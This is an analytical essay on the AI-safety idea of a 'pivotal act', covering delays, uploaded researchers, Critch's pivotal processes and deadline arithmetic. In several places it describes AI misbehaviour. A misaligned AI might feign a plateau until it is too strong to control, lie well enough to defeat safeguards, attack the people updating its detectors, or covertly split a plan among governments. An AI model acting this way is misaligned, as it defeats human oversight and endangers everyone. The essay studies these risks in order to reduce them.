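These figures assume that everyone knows how long the delay will last, which is optimistic. In 2022 a critic of MIRI's strategy doubted that any arrangement in which a handful of people used AI to hold everyone else back could be stable, even if those people were the UN Security Council. The critic argued that controls on one type of chip would not work forever, because people can compute in other ways, and that those in charge would be greatly tempted to use their AI for other purposes. Suppose the delay has a constant chance of collapsing each year and lasts D years on average. The probability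 that researchers finish before it collapses is then D/(D + 20). For a delay that lasts 60 years on average, this is 75%, compared with 95% for a delay of exactly 60 years.

The 20-year mean is also a guess. If the true mean is equally likely to be 20 or 200 years, a 60-year delay has a 60% chance of being long enough.

| Delay | Fixed length, mean time needed 20 years | Uncertain length with this average, mean time needed 20 years | Fixed length, mean time needed either 20 or 200 years |
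|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| 20 years | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| 60 years | 95% | 75% | 60% |

All the numbers are invented, and they are probabilities of solving alignment in time, not of winning, since somebody would still have to use the solution well. But they support the commenter's preference for open-ended delays. Under the exponential assumption, researchers who have worked for 20 years without success should expect to need another 20. If the delay ends on schedule at that point, they have gained only the extra years of life, but they still have a good chance of succeeding if they can extend it.

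In reply to the critic, a defender of MIRI's strategy argued that stopping everyone from destroying the world with AGI would let humanity wait, and that people could end the wait early if it proved unnecessary. The critic preferred to work out the full theory of alignment before AGI arrives and spread it widely, so that whoever builds AGI first will know what to do with it. If researchers could do that in time, nobody would need the delay. The defender thought this very unlikely, expecting people to need decades of experience with working AGI first.

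Waiting also has costs, and how much they count depends on whose interests one considers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only people who are alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that they would have 1,400 if a successful one cured ageing. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises their life expectancy if

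(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom let the risk fall over time as safety research advanced, both very fast and very slow progress favoured a short wait. Fast progress soon removes most of the danger, and with slow progress people die while they wait for very little improvement. The longest waits were best when safety improved at a fairly slow pace that was still quick enough to be worth waiting for. Only when the risk was extremely high and research hardly reduced it did the model recommend never launching.

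When progress is slow, a delay that would be far too long for Bostrom's purposes could easily be pivotal under the effect criterion. Deaths over a few decades are terrible, but they barely affect the value of the world a billion years later, so on that scale waiting makes sense as long as research reduces the danger by more than waiting adds. Waiting can add danger because other disasters, such as a war fought with engineered diseases, may happen in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of this background risk.

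The timing of a delay can matter as much as its length. Bostrom found that, for many of the settings he tried, it is best to move quickly until AGI is available and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This fits the view of Raemon's commenter that alignment will be easier once people can study AGI itself. If that is right, a year of delay just before deployment may be worth several years of delay now. But Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

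Even advocates of a very long ban seem to have a plan for using the time. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but apparently favour building superintelligence eventually, after using the ban to create a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses who would help humanity through the transition.

### The uploaded researchers

In Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, the researchers gain time by being sped up, without any interference with their rivals. A limited AI can build machines at the molecular scale, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in much detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as few errors as possible. The AI works out how to build the device without simulating whole human brains to test it.

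At 10,000 times normal speed, each of the fifty uploads would live through 10,000 years in one calendar year, and could do a century of unhurried research in less than four days. Having that much time each probably matters more than their combined total of 500,000 researcher-years. An ordinary research field could reach that total by employing 50,000 people for a decade, but each person would have only ten years to try an idea, see it fail and think of a better one.

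Other AI projects would carry on as before, but the upload would give the fifty people practically unlimited time to check their work. Without it, they would be in an arms race with the rest of the world at equal speed.

The example is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that a pivotal act must stop or delay dangerous AI, because the upload does neither. It gives more time only to the people trying to solve alignment, and it counts as pivotal because it greatly improves their chance of success, even though success is uncertain.

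In the exponential model, the uploads would complete the average 20 years of work in about 18 hours. This assumes that the work consists entirely of thinking. If some of the 20 years are spent training large AI systems and observing what they do, or persuading governments to adopt the results, the uploads have to wait for the outside world. A problem that needed 19 years of thought and one year of experiments would still take them slightly more than a year, so rivals who were six months from building a lethal AI would finish first.

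Others have doubted that the plan could ever start. They usually argue that computers able to run people at such speeds could also run AI that is better than people, so superhuman AI would exist before anyone could upload a researcher. One reply was that a second limited AI could design the fast computers, and that getting a limited AI to do the neuroscience well would be harder. The order of events matters, but the operators would not need a long lead. Even a one-month lead over their rivals would give the researchers more than 800 subjective years.

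### Stopping rivals without gaining time

Thomas Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, argued that even uploaded researchers with no rivals might have to hurry. In his scenario, a group of people repeatedly enhance their own intelligence, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They eventually build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from all competing projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. The group can launch a sovereign AI, which would act on its own to shape the future, by majority vote. A majority can also take away members' votes, in case an enhancement goes wrong.

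The latest generation then realises that the newest version of the method has changed its members' values. The others could discover this at any moment and disenfranchise them. This gives them a strong reason to launch a sovereign AI quickly, while they can still influence the details, and a proposal that nobody has properly analysed is already available. They are also the most capable minds in the group, so they may well persuade the others that waiting is dangerous.

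Cederborg calls this internal time pressure, and ordinary politics could produce it too. Suppose a large population controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum to launch a sovereign one. A faction that has two thirds of the vote today but is losing supporters every year may prefer to launch now, before the other side can block it.

Haste would be dangerous because a goal can look good for years and still contain a terrible flaw. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version settles disagreements through a kind of parliament, and it gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. The flaw went unnoticed for a long time, even though the proposal was fairly prominent. The enhanced researchers might not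 notice such a flaw either, because making an AI pursue a given goal and finding out what is wrong with the goal are different skills.

The story depends on many details, and Cederborg acknowledges that each makes it less likely. Cederborg included them to show that no one can assume removing rivals leaves plenty of time. One coherent scenario is enough to show that, but it doesn't show that internal time pressure is common.

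The post was originally titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". Wentworth objected that something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act, and quoted Arbital's wording about settling a win or drastically raising its probability. Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that an act can be pivotal even if it might not buy ample time, because uploading researchers is pivotal on the same Arbital page even though the researchers might fail. He added that the limited AI in the post was equivalent to that example and would drastically raise the probability of a win. Wentworth marked his agreement with this reply.

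Cederborg pointed out that people regularly use "pivotal act" for shutting down all competing projects, and thought that Wentworth and Yudkowsky had done so too. Wentworth's original comment reached an agreement score of plus seven after he had accepted the correction, which suggests that the idea of ample time is hard to dislodge.

Randall was right about the text, but the uploaded researchers are not the clearest counterexample to Wentworth's rule, because they have ample subjective time but no certainty of success. Wentworth was talking about acts that do not buy ample time, while Randall's reply was about acts that might not. Human intelligence enhancement is a better counterexample because it is on Arbital's list even though it neither delays anyone nor gives anyone more subjective time. An act that secured a win immediately would not need to buy any time. Wentworth's rule works well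 for acts whose only benefit is delay, like destroying the existing chips, and he may have been thinking mainly of those.

Cederborg later described a case in which a clearly pivotal act leaves people in a rush. The UN Security Council authorises an AI, which permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects and rules out any outcome worse than extinction. Without it, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. But internal time pressure means that a sovereign AI must follow very soon, so a global electorate has little time to choose its goal. Every proposed goal would lead to a win except one, whose hidden flaw would cause humanity to die out gently over a few dozen generations. If there were ten proposals, each equally likely to be chosen, the act would have raised the chance of a win from almost nothing to 90%, which makes it pivotal by the effect criterion even though it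 gives people hardly any extra time.

Randall had urged Cederborg to keep the original title, but Cederborg changed it because calling the first scenario's AI a "Pivotal Act AI" implied that launching it was good, which Cederborg had meant to leave open. The launch raised the probability of a win, but also the probability that someone would successfully build a sovereign AI with a terrible goal, which could be far worse than extinction.

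Defining a pivotal act by how much it raises the probability of a win treats every other outcome as the same. Suppose an act raises the chance of a win from 10% to 50%, but in the remaining half of cases it replaces extinction with something much worse. Under this definition, the act is still a gain of 40 percentage points. Arbital's opening definition handles the case better, since an act that leads to something worse than extinction has not made a "large positive difference".

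## Must it be sudden?

In Cederborg's last scenario, the UN Security Council could transform humanity's prospects by switching on one AI. Enhancing human intelligence would take years, even if everything went well. Either might greatly raise the chance of a win, but many people would hesitate to call the enhancement a pivotal act because it doesn't seem sudden. They are applying the suddenness condition, which requires the change to be a short, distinct event.

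People who call an act sudden may mean that it is short, that its effects come quickly, that somebody finishes it before a rival's AI causes a catastrophe, or that people can recognise it as a turning point while it is happening. An act can have one of these features without the others. For example, governments can sign a treaty in a minute and wait thirty years for the benefits. A laboratory can spend ten years developing a defence against engineered diseases and still finish before anyone releases one.

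### What the definition requires

A pivotal act need not be short. The first example on Yudkowsky's Arbital list is human intelligence enhancement, and if that were done by altering embryos, the first enhanced adults would be about two decades away. Brain implants might be quicker, but even an advocate of that approach says that nearly all current funding goes to prosthetics. The list also includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which someone would have to keep doing for as long as the danger lasted.

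Counting only the last step as the pivotal act, such as the day when the first enhanced researcher starts work, would make any project sudden, because every long project has a short last step.

The effects need not come quickly either. Yudkowsky looks for a difference a billion years later, and he expects the uploaded researchers to spend decades or centuries of subjective time on alignment while only days pass for everyone else. Enhanced humans, however, would have to do their research at ordinary speed. An act can also raise the chance of a win immediately but take much longer to change anything visible. Similarly, a vaccine immediately raises a child's chance of reaching old age, although the benefit may not appear for decades.

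Arbital's definition includes no deadline, but the effect criterion implies one, because a programme that would have worked in year 20 is useless if everyone dies in year 12. The estimate of P(win | act) therefore already accounts for the deadline, and adding it as a separate condition would count it twice. The deadline also depends on how soon someone could build a lethal AI, so a programme that takes twenty years is fast enough if nobody can build one for fifty.

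It is less clear whether people must recognise the turning point. Yudkowsky calls the upload a hinge because the best strategy changes drastically, but that can happen without anyone noticing. In his card game, somebody could swap the undealt cards while the players looked away, and the odds would be very different even though the game looked the same. He does suggest recognition when he imagines a clever use for his theorem-proving AI that would lead straight to a win, with people aware of what they still had to do. But he seems to be describing one happy possibility, and he does not make this awareness a condition. Newspapers would report the signing of the ten-year inspection agreement, but the day inspectors closed the last important gap might matter more and pass unnoticed.

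### Kulveit and Bensinger

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented on Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that he wanted people to stop using the term. He thought it artificially divided a continuous range of possible actions and encouraged heroic plans, which he said are "mostly not the way you improve safety of complex systems". Borrowing a phrase from the writer David Chapman, he called the concept a wrong-way reduction, one that replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. He doubted that looking for a clear-cut act, such as destroying GPUs with nanobots, was easier than reducing the risk in less tidy ways. He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

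Bensinger replied that AGI destroys the world by default. He argued that various deliberate actions could prevent this, but that humanity would not get from 2022 to a wonderful future through a smooth process without major events along the way. He was unimpressed by general rules about complex situations, because people can't tell from the rule whether they are facing an exception, and if they are, those who rely on it too heavily die. He thought treating AGI as one more complex event discards nearly all the relevant information, including facts about computer science and how engineers build AI systems.

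Bensinger thought the lack of past examples was weak evidence too, because AGI is new and only faintly resembles the arrival of human intelligence. That comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks a pivotal act must be sudden, because the arrival of human intelligence took an extremely long time and nobody at the time could have recognised it. It may be the best past example of an event on this scale, although it was not an act, since nobody set out to do it.

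Bensinger answered that the tidy problem only seems harder because concrete plans make the difficulty easier to see. He thought effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, had mostly made the opposite mistake of staying vague, which let them feel hopeful without facing unpleasant trade-offs.

Kulveit thought Bensinger had combined two claims: that no smooth path to a good future exists, which Kulveit found very implausible, and that humanity won't take one without deliberate effort, which he found plausible. He expected developers to want some parts of alignment as AI systems became more powerful, because aligned systems perform better and alignment research can help in designing competitive products. He did not claim this incentive would be enough, but he thought incentives, culture and useful theory could together become strong enough to steer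 AI development without any event that looked important when it happened.

He also complained that Bensinger had exaggerated his view of heroism. He said that heroic acts sometimes work, and claimed only that most safety comes from elsewhere. A nuclear power plant is safe mainly because engineers intervene at many points and add layers of defence that stop a failure from spreading. Firefighters can still save the plant in some accidents by providing emergency cooling, and a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor.

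The argument resumed that month in a discussion of Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Kulveit said the definition rules out considering a process that would probably persuade another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. He suspected that he and Bensinger disagreed because they started with different assumptions about whether change is usually smooth. Their different estimates of how likely doom is might matter too, since people who expect to lose anyway have more reason to gamble.

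Bensinger regarded a pivotal act as a specific solution to a specific problem, not a desperate gamble. He based the need for speed on his beliefs about AGI rather than on a general belief in sudden change. Inventions begin to work at particular times, he argued, and general intelligence is useful across many fields. An AI that is an excellent physicist could probably learn chemistry too, because the two subjects require much of the same thinking. If AGI is therefore a sudden and dangerous development, people will have to act fast.

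Near the end, Kulveit gave about a 2–5% chance that the solution would be acts planned as pivotal acts. Bensinger gave a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved at all, it will be saved by pivotal processes, Critch's alternative.

Most of this disagreement is about forecasts, such as whether smooth paths exist, whether commercial incentives favour alignment and whether AGI will arrive abruptly. Settling these questions would not require changing the definition. Kulveit's example of persuading developers concerns the definition, but Arbital's wording does not exclude it. At 20% of developers a year, the process would reach all of them in five years. If that drastically raised the chance of a win, it would meet the effect criterion, though one year's progress alone probably would not.

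Kulveit is more convincing when he says the term influences which plans people consider. Many readers do picture one devastating blow, even if the definition allows other kinds of act. Bensinger is right that we can't work out the exceptions to a general rule from the rule itself, but the rule is still a reasonable starting point for someone who isn't convinced by his more specific arguments about AGI.

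### Steep change and true jumps

Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes between a graph that jumps from one level to another and one that rises so steeply that it looks like a jump from a distance. On a steep slope there are always systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. Developers can catch such a system, study it and try again. With a true jump, they may get no such warning.

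One commenter thought this distinction would make no practical difference if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The commenter expected people to waste even two years, but thought thirty years would be different. Kulveit replied that developers with a fast enough monitoring system could still stop the training. Someone else objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level until it was too strong to control.

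Other commenters suggested judging suddenness by whether the change outpaces people's ability to respond, which seems a better test than any fixed number of hours. An automatic shutdown system can easily respond within a day, while countries may need more than five years to negotiate a treaty and set up the inspections it requires.

Smooth progress does not guarantee more time to act safely, either. Another comment on *Continuity Assumptions* distinguished when an AI could kill everyone from when people with AI's help could perform a pivotal act. The commenter read Yudkowsky as expecting the lethal ability to come first, which could happen even if AI improves gradually. If the gap between the two is five years and the risk of catastrophe during it is 10% a year, humanity has a 41% chance of perishing before the pivotal act becomes possible. If AI improved half as fast and the gap grew to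 ten years, the chance would be 65%, unless people used the extra time to lower the yearly risk.

### The deadline in numbers

Consider a programme that takes 20 years, provides no protection until it is complete, and then ends the danger permanently. If the risk of catastrophe is r in every year that humanity has survived so far, the chance that the programme finishes first is

(1 − r)^20

This is about 12% at a yearly risk of 10%, and about 82% at a yearly risk of 1%. The people running the programme might do the same work in either case.

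Whether the programme is pivotal also depends on the baseline. Suppose that without it, the danger would last 100 years and then end for some other reason, and that surviving the danger is enough for a win. The table gives the chance of a win with no programme, with the 20-year programme, and with one that does the same job in five years.

| Yearly risk | No programme | 20-year programme | 5-year programme |
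|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 81.8% | 95.1% |
| 2% | 13.3% | 66.8% | 90.4% |
| 10% | Below 0.1% | 12.2% | 59.0% |
| 20% | Below 0.1% | 1.2% | 32.8% |

The 20-year programme adds about 45 percentage points at a yearly risk of 1%, but only 12 points at 10%. With a threshold of 30 points, it would be pivotal at 1% but not at 10%, nor at 0.1%, where there is little danger to remove. A programme of this length helps most when the yearly risk is about 2%, which is high enough to make a catastrophe likely within the century but low enough to leave a good chance of finishing.

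The odds ratio gives a very different ranking. The programme multiplies the odds of a win by about 8 at a yearly risk of 1%, and by more than 5,000 at 10%, because the odds without it are then so close to zero. Someone using this measure might call the slow programme more pivotal in the world where it usually fails.

Speed matters far more when the yearly risk of catastrophe is high. Finishing a pivotal act in five years instead of twenty raises the chance of finishing before a catastrophe by less than 2 percentage points if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but by about 47 points if it is 10%. Someone who insists that a pivotal act must be fast may therefore be assuming a high yearly risk without saying so.

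One LessWrong commenter described how such a forecast had affected their career. They had gone into neuroscience to work on enhancing human intelligence, expecting AGI to be 80 to 100 years away. A few years into a PhD, they expected AGI sooner, and the academic obstacles looked worse. Enhancement would have been just as valuable as before, but they had less reason to expect it in time.

### Whether small changes add up

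The programme in the table does all its good at the end, so it doesn't fairly represent Kulveit's layered measures. Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 10% and many small improvements cut it by a fifth every year, to 8% in the second year and 6.4% in the third. If the cuts continue forever, humanity's chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 60%. A single act that left the risk at 10% for five years and then removed it completely would give a 59% chance. The gradual process therefore has almost the same effect as the single act, even though it has no obvious turning point.

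No single year's cut in risk would achieve much. If people lowered the yearly risk from 10% to 8% and then stopped, a catastrophe would still be almost certain within a century. Someone who assessed the cuts one at a time would conclude that none was pivotal, even though together they save the world in most cases.

Yudkowsky's card game makes it easy to overlook the combined effect of small steps. He says that a card raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal. But eighty cards that each added one percentage point could take the deck from 10% red to 90%, the same change as his pivotal card makes. Arbital does not explain how to classify the eighty together, but they count as pivotal if one event can consist of many small steps.

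But small changes do not always add up. Another participant in Raemon's thread thought that many vague plans sound helpful but would not get humanity out of the acute risk period, even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking at what point a plan is supposed to reach safety, but he rejected the assumption that small changes generally don't add up. In the example above, if the cuts stopped once the yearly risk had fallen to 2%, humanity would have only about a 10% chance of getting through the first century.

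The measures also have to work independently. Ten safeguards that each stop a fifth of the remaining danger would leave only 11% of the original danger. But if all ten depended on detecting when an AI is lying, an AI that lied well enough might get past all of them. Nuclear engineers also have to worry about shared weaknesses, but a misaligned AI might actively look for gaps in its safeguards, unlike a reactor. This is probably the most serious problem with Kulveit's analogy.

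In the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit suggested a possible gradual path. No single AI could kill everyone in 2022, and he proposed trying to keep it that way as AI improved, rather than building an AI that could kill everyone and relying on it to be nice. He pointed out that an economy can grow a great deal without one person coming to own everything.

The commenter who raised the 24-hour scenario liked the goal but doubted that people could achieve it. People would need defences against nanobots, engineered plagues, attacks on power grids and attempts to trick countries into nuclear war, and each would have to be ready before a rogue AI could exploit its absence. Some defences might be technically harder than the attacks. Others would require steps that military officials are unlikely to allow, such as giving a trusted AI access to the computers that control nuclear weapons.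 The commenter conceded that humanity could probably survive the failure of any one defence except the one against nanobots, but expected several to fail.

Another commenter compared the gradual approach to the hope that medical research will add more than one year to life expectancy every year, so that people can keep postponing death without a complete cure for ageing. Safety work could similarly keep postponing a catastrophe. The commenter thought this depended on how abruptly AI becomes powerful, because a very rapid change would leave no time to improve safety gradually.

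### How soon the deadline may come

By late 2026, many forecasters expected AI to take over AI research very soon. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then predicted that an AI able to take over AI research would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, had previously put the median date at around 2030. The group's forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

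Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a similar warning in public lectures in November 2026. He expected AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it began to automate AI research. He saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

Others were less sure that the change was so close. One commentator on the AI Futures Project's forecast put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. Someone else, who gave no date, argued that an AI could automate all human work only if it learned from as little data as people do, because new situations come up all the time.

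Counting the forecasts of rapid change overstates the evidence for it. The AI Futures Project said METR's report had influenced its new dates more than any other source, so the two are not independent evidence. Christiano said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events from which to calculate the risk of a takeover, and that any number was a subjective opinion.

Suppose, for illustration, that full automation arrived in 2040. A 20-year programme that started in December 2026 would end in 2046, six years too late, while a ten-year inspection agreement would end in 2036, with four years to spare. If the AI Futures Project is right, both would probably finish far too late. But full automation may be the wrong deadline. People might remain safe for decades afterwards, or they might unknowingly lose the ability to change the outcome before AI had automated everything.

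Such forecasts are also hard to convert into a yearly risk. Christiano thought that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover roughly 50% likely, but he did not say over what period. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years and then continued at the same rate, the yearly risk would be about 7%, and a 20-year programme would have a 25% chance of finishing before a takeover. If it were spread over three years, the yearly risk would be about 21%, and the programme's chance would be only 1%.

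The danger might not continue at a steady rate, though. Suppose humanity faces a single 50% risk of losing control for good in the next few years, and no further danger if it avoids that. A 20-year programme would then have a 50% chance of being completed, but it would make no difference, because humanity would either have lost control before it could use the results or be safe without them.

If the risk continues from year to year, people can also try to extend a short deadline, as in Christiano's proposal to slow down. Even a partial slowdown that cut the yearly risk from 10% to 5% would raise the 20-year programme's chance of finishing in time from 12% to 36%.

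## Must it be one act by one agent?

A slowdown that halved the yearly risk of catastrophe would probably need several governments and many companies to cooperate. If it saved humanity, some people would call it a pivotal act. Others would not, because they apply the unity condition, under which a pivotal act must be one act by one agent.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require it to be one act by one agent. Critch's does, and in June 2022 he proposed two other terms for changes that many people can bring about together.

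### Acts, outcomes and processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed that humanity may need a large change of direction to become safe, but he objected to getting the whole change from one person, institution or AI system. He uses "pivotal outcome" for a state of the world that puts humanity on a safe path. An agent that brings one about alone has performed a pivotal act, while many agents that each do part of the work have carried out a pivotal process.

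Critch's example of an outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A worldwide network of devices also shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics. A single institution that imposed this system on the world would be performing a pivotal act. If several states and companies each did part of the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory, they would be carrying out a pivotal process. Critch admitted that the system would need many more details and improvements before it could make anyone safe, but asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work.

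The finished system could be identical either way, so Critch's terms classify a change by how it came about, which is sometimes hard to do. Suppose one company designs the entire system and gives the plans away, and forty governments choose to install it. The governments do most of the work, but the company has made almost all the decisions about what to build. Critch's word "imposed" suggests that he cares whether the rest of the world had a choice, which doesn't depend on the number of builders. Forty governments could hire one contractor to build everything without having anything imposed on them, and ten governments could build the system together and force it on the rest.

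Critch's earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, also suggests that the number of agents was not his main concern. He argued there that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. He did not object to another institution preparing to shut down runaway technology. If an international agency with that job shut down a lethal AI project and ended the danger, a single institution would have performed a pivotal act, and Critch might well approve.

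He preferred processes partly because he thought it was safer for many institutions to make a change piece by piece than to alter the whole world at once. He also thought this would be easier, mainly because a lab that plans to change the world alone alarms everyone else. Developers could get help by showing surprising new AI abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology. He accepted that coordinating many actors is harder, and he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

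A reader of the earlier post suggested that plans involve a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned, planet-sized computer in a basement would need no political support, and someone with unlimited political power would need no technology. Realistic plans need some of both. Critch liked that this turned an either-or choice into a trade-off. But a political plan doesn't need many people behind it, since the reader's example of unlimited political power was a single agent, a national leader who becomes ruler of the world.

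### Filling in the immune system

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less scary only because Critch had left it vague. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had at least been frank, in his own GPU example, about how frightening such plans are. He also asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite the world's software until nobody could break into it, even by exploiting hardware flaws such as Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program changes data in one part of a memory chip by rapidly and repeatedly accessing adjacent parts.

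A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems thought people overrate such attacks. Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software and can run code on the target for minutes or days. The commenter knew of no real attack in the eight years since researchers discovered the flaw. The commenter also sketched a cautious design for the monitors. A group of computers would inspect network traffic but could send only fixed-format alerts to a central supervisor, which would have no connection to the wider internet. Each computer would also signal about a hundred times a second that it was still working, and people would review every alert before anyone acted on it.

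This would help protect the supervisor from tampering, but nobody knew how to recognise a rogue AI. Someone else pointed out that imprecise detectors would either shut down every computer or miss a rogue AI. Precise detectors would probably need constant updates to keep up with new AI systems, and a rogue AI could attack the people who wrote the updates.

The security specialist also thought that non-nuclear pulse emitters depend on chemical warheads, which would make Critch's network more like a missile system. If the network were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, someone would have to decide whether to fire a missile into that country.

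Critch's distinction doesn't settle who would make that decision. Many states could build the system together and then hand it to a single authority, which would have exactly the power that worried Yudkowsky. One reader of Critch's post proposed something similar, an uploaded human who would control all AI development through extensive surveillance. In a hypothetical case from Mayer, one person writes an article about alignment that is so clear, and spreads so widely, that its readers become practically unable to build a misaligned AGI by accident. Control is then spread across everyone who has read the article. So the number of agents who make the world safe can differ from the number who control it afterwards, and people who fear a world dictatorship have more reason to care about the second number.

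Yudkowsky's questions show that a process can be as frightening as an act, but not that Critch drew the distinction in the wrong place. They are a stronger objection to his claim that processes are more practical. Another reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argued that the general advantages of distributed plans are irrelevant if nobody can describe a good one. That reader could see how a powerful AGI could make the world safe by ensuring that nobody else had the hardware to build one, but not how a distributed process could do the same.

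### Bensinger's reasons for keeping both

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to considering only processes. He guessed that something fairly local and act-like would prove necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting all GPUs. He also didn't want to rule out any options, because he thought the problem was already extremely hard. He worried that plans with many steps and actors would hide the step that was supposed to save the world, making mistakes harder to spot. He also expected design by committee to slow down and ruin projects that might otherwise have succeeded.

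His own favourite example involves one project but is much less destructive than melting GPUs. The project uses an AGI to upload its best thinkers and runs thousands of very fast copies of them. The copies watch AI development around the world and intervene locally before anyone does something dangerous. He said that if people looking for milder plans like this one found a process that was more likely to work, they should obviously choose the process.

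He also questioned what Critch meant by "safer". A plan can be safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or because a disaster from any cause is less likely to follow it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked testing for the disease. This lowered the risk that a test would harm someone, but in Bensinger's view the lack of tests did much more harm. In the same way, if forty governments argued for ten years about where to install the emitters, they would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but one might happen in the meantime. Since Bensinger expected only a few years between the invention of AGI and disaster, he regarded every unnecessary step as dangerous.

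This is a good objection to Critch's claim that piecemeal change is safer, at least for anyone who shares Bensinger's short deadline. But it is not a reason to adopt or reject the unity condition, because someone could prefer acts to processes and still want separate names for them.

Another reader doubted that developers' preferences would matter. If a lab had an aligned AGI, its staff would presumably ask it whether to act alone or work with others, and it would recommend whichever was better. Someone replied that a process might finish before then, for example by ensuring that nobody built an autonomous AGI until researchers had solved alignment. The reader accepted this but thought a huge technical project to solve alignment would have a much better chance. Their exchange also raises a hard case for Critch's terms. An AGI might persuade a hundred governments to contribute one small part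 each without telling any of them about the rest, so a hundred agents would carry out a plan that only the AGI knew in full.

### Multilateral pivotal acts

Others in the debate used the term without the unity condition. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Wentworth asked whether aiming for a unilateral pivotal act would reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a "multilateral pivotal act", meaning one that all the major governments carry out jointly. In Critch's terms, a multilateral pivotal act is a contradiction, because a change that many governments make together is a process.

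Wentworth believed that aiming to act unilaterally makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react. If that means at least a hundred times as likely, the multilateral plan can have at most a 1% chance, since no probability can exceed 100%. The comparison therefore depends on thinking that cooperation between governments is almost hopeless.

In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that pivotal acts aren't inherently unilateral, and that an ordinary moratorium would count if it helped. The other participant called a plan unilateral if it used superhuman enforcement tools, even if a government agency carried it out, because it would take almost everyone else with influence over the future by surprise. On this usage, a plan is unilateral because of how everyone else experiences it, regardless of how many people carry it out. Elsewhere,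 a critic of the whole concept thought that if the world agreed on a pivotal act, that would just be regulation.

If the ten-year inspection agreement worked, Wentworth could call it a multilateral pivotal act, Critch would call it a pivotal process, and the critic would call it regulation, even if all three agreed on every fact about it.

### One agent, one act, one plan

A reader of Mayer disliked the term "pivotal act" because it implies that a single action has to remove the risk. The reader argued that if AI improves over months or longer, people and AI systems will probably reduce the risk through many actions. The reader also thought talk of a single action sounded authoritarian and fantastical to anyone involved in real politics.

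Mayer answered that people can describe any sequence of actions as one action. If someone does X, then Y, then Z, we can define a new action

ω = [X, Y, Z]

and say that the person did ω. Uploading a human would take a great many steps over a long time, and "upload a human" is just a short name for all of them. Mayer was therefore happy to count a plan made up of many small actions as a pivotal act, provided it would save humanity with very high probability.

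This answers the reader's objection, but it makes the single-act requirement empty. By the same method, we could count everything anybody does this century as one act, which would be pivotal if humanity won. Mayer's definition also assumes that somebody performs ω. If France, a chip company and a university independently do X, Y and Z, all three parts of ω have happened, but nobody has performed ω.

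In Mayer's examples, a plan connects the parts. A plan can also connect the actions of many agents, so we should count agents, acts and plans separately. The table assumes that each case reaches a pivotal outcome.

| Case | Agents | Acts | Plans | Critch's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab switches on a system that disables all rival chips and any replacements | One | One | One | Pivotal act |
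| A government spends twenty years enhancing human intelligence | One | Many | One | Probably a pivotal act |
| Ten states carry out a common treaty | Many | Many | One | Pivotal process |
| Companies secure their own products for profit until the whole internet is safe | Many | Many | No common plan | Pivotal process |

Critch's "process" covers both the treaty and the companies. The ten states have to reach an agreement and trust one another to keep it, whereas the companies only need a reason to secure their own products. But nobody is then responsible for checking whether the companies' efforts together achieve safety. Critch was probably thinking of something more like the treaty, because he emphasised how many coordination problems a process would have to solve.

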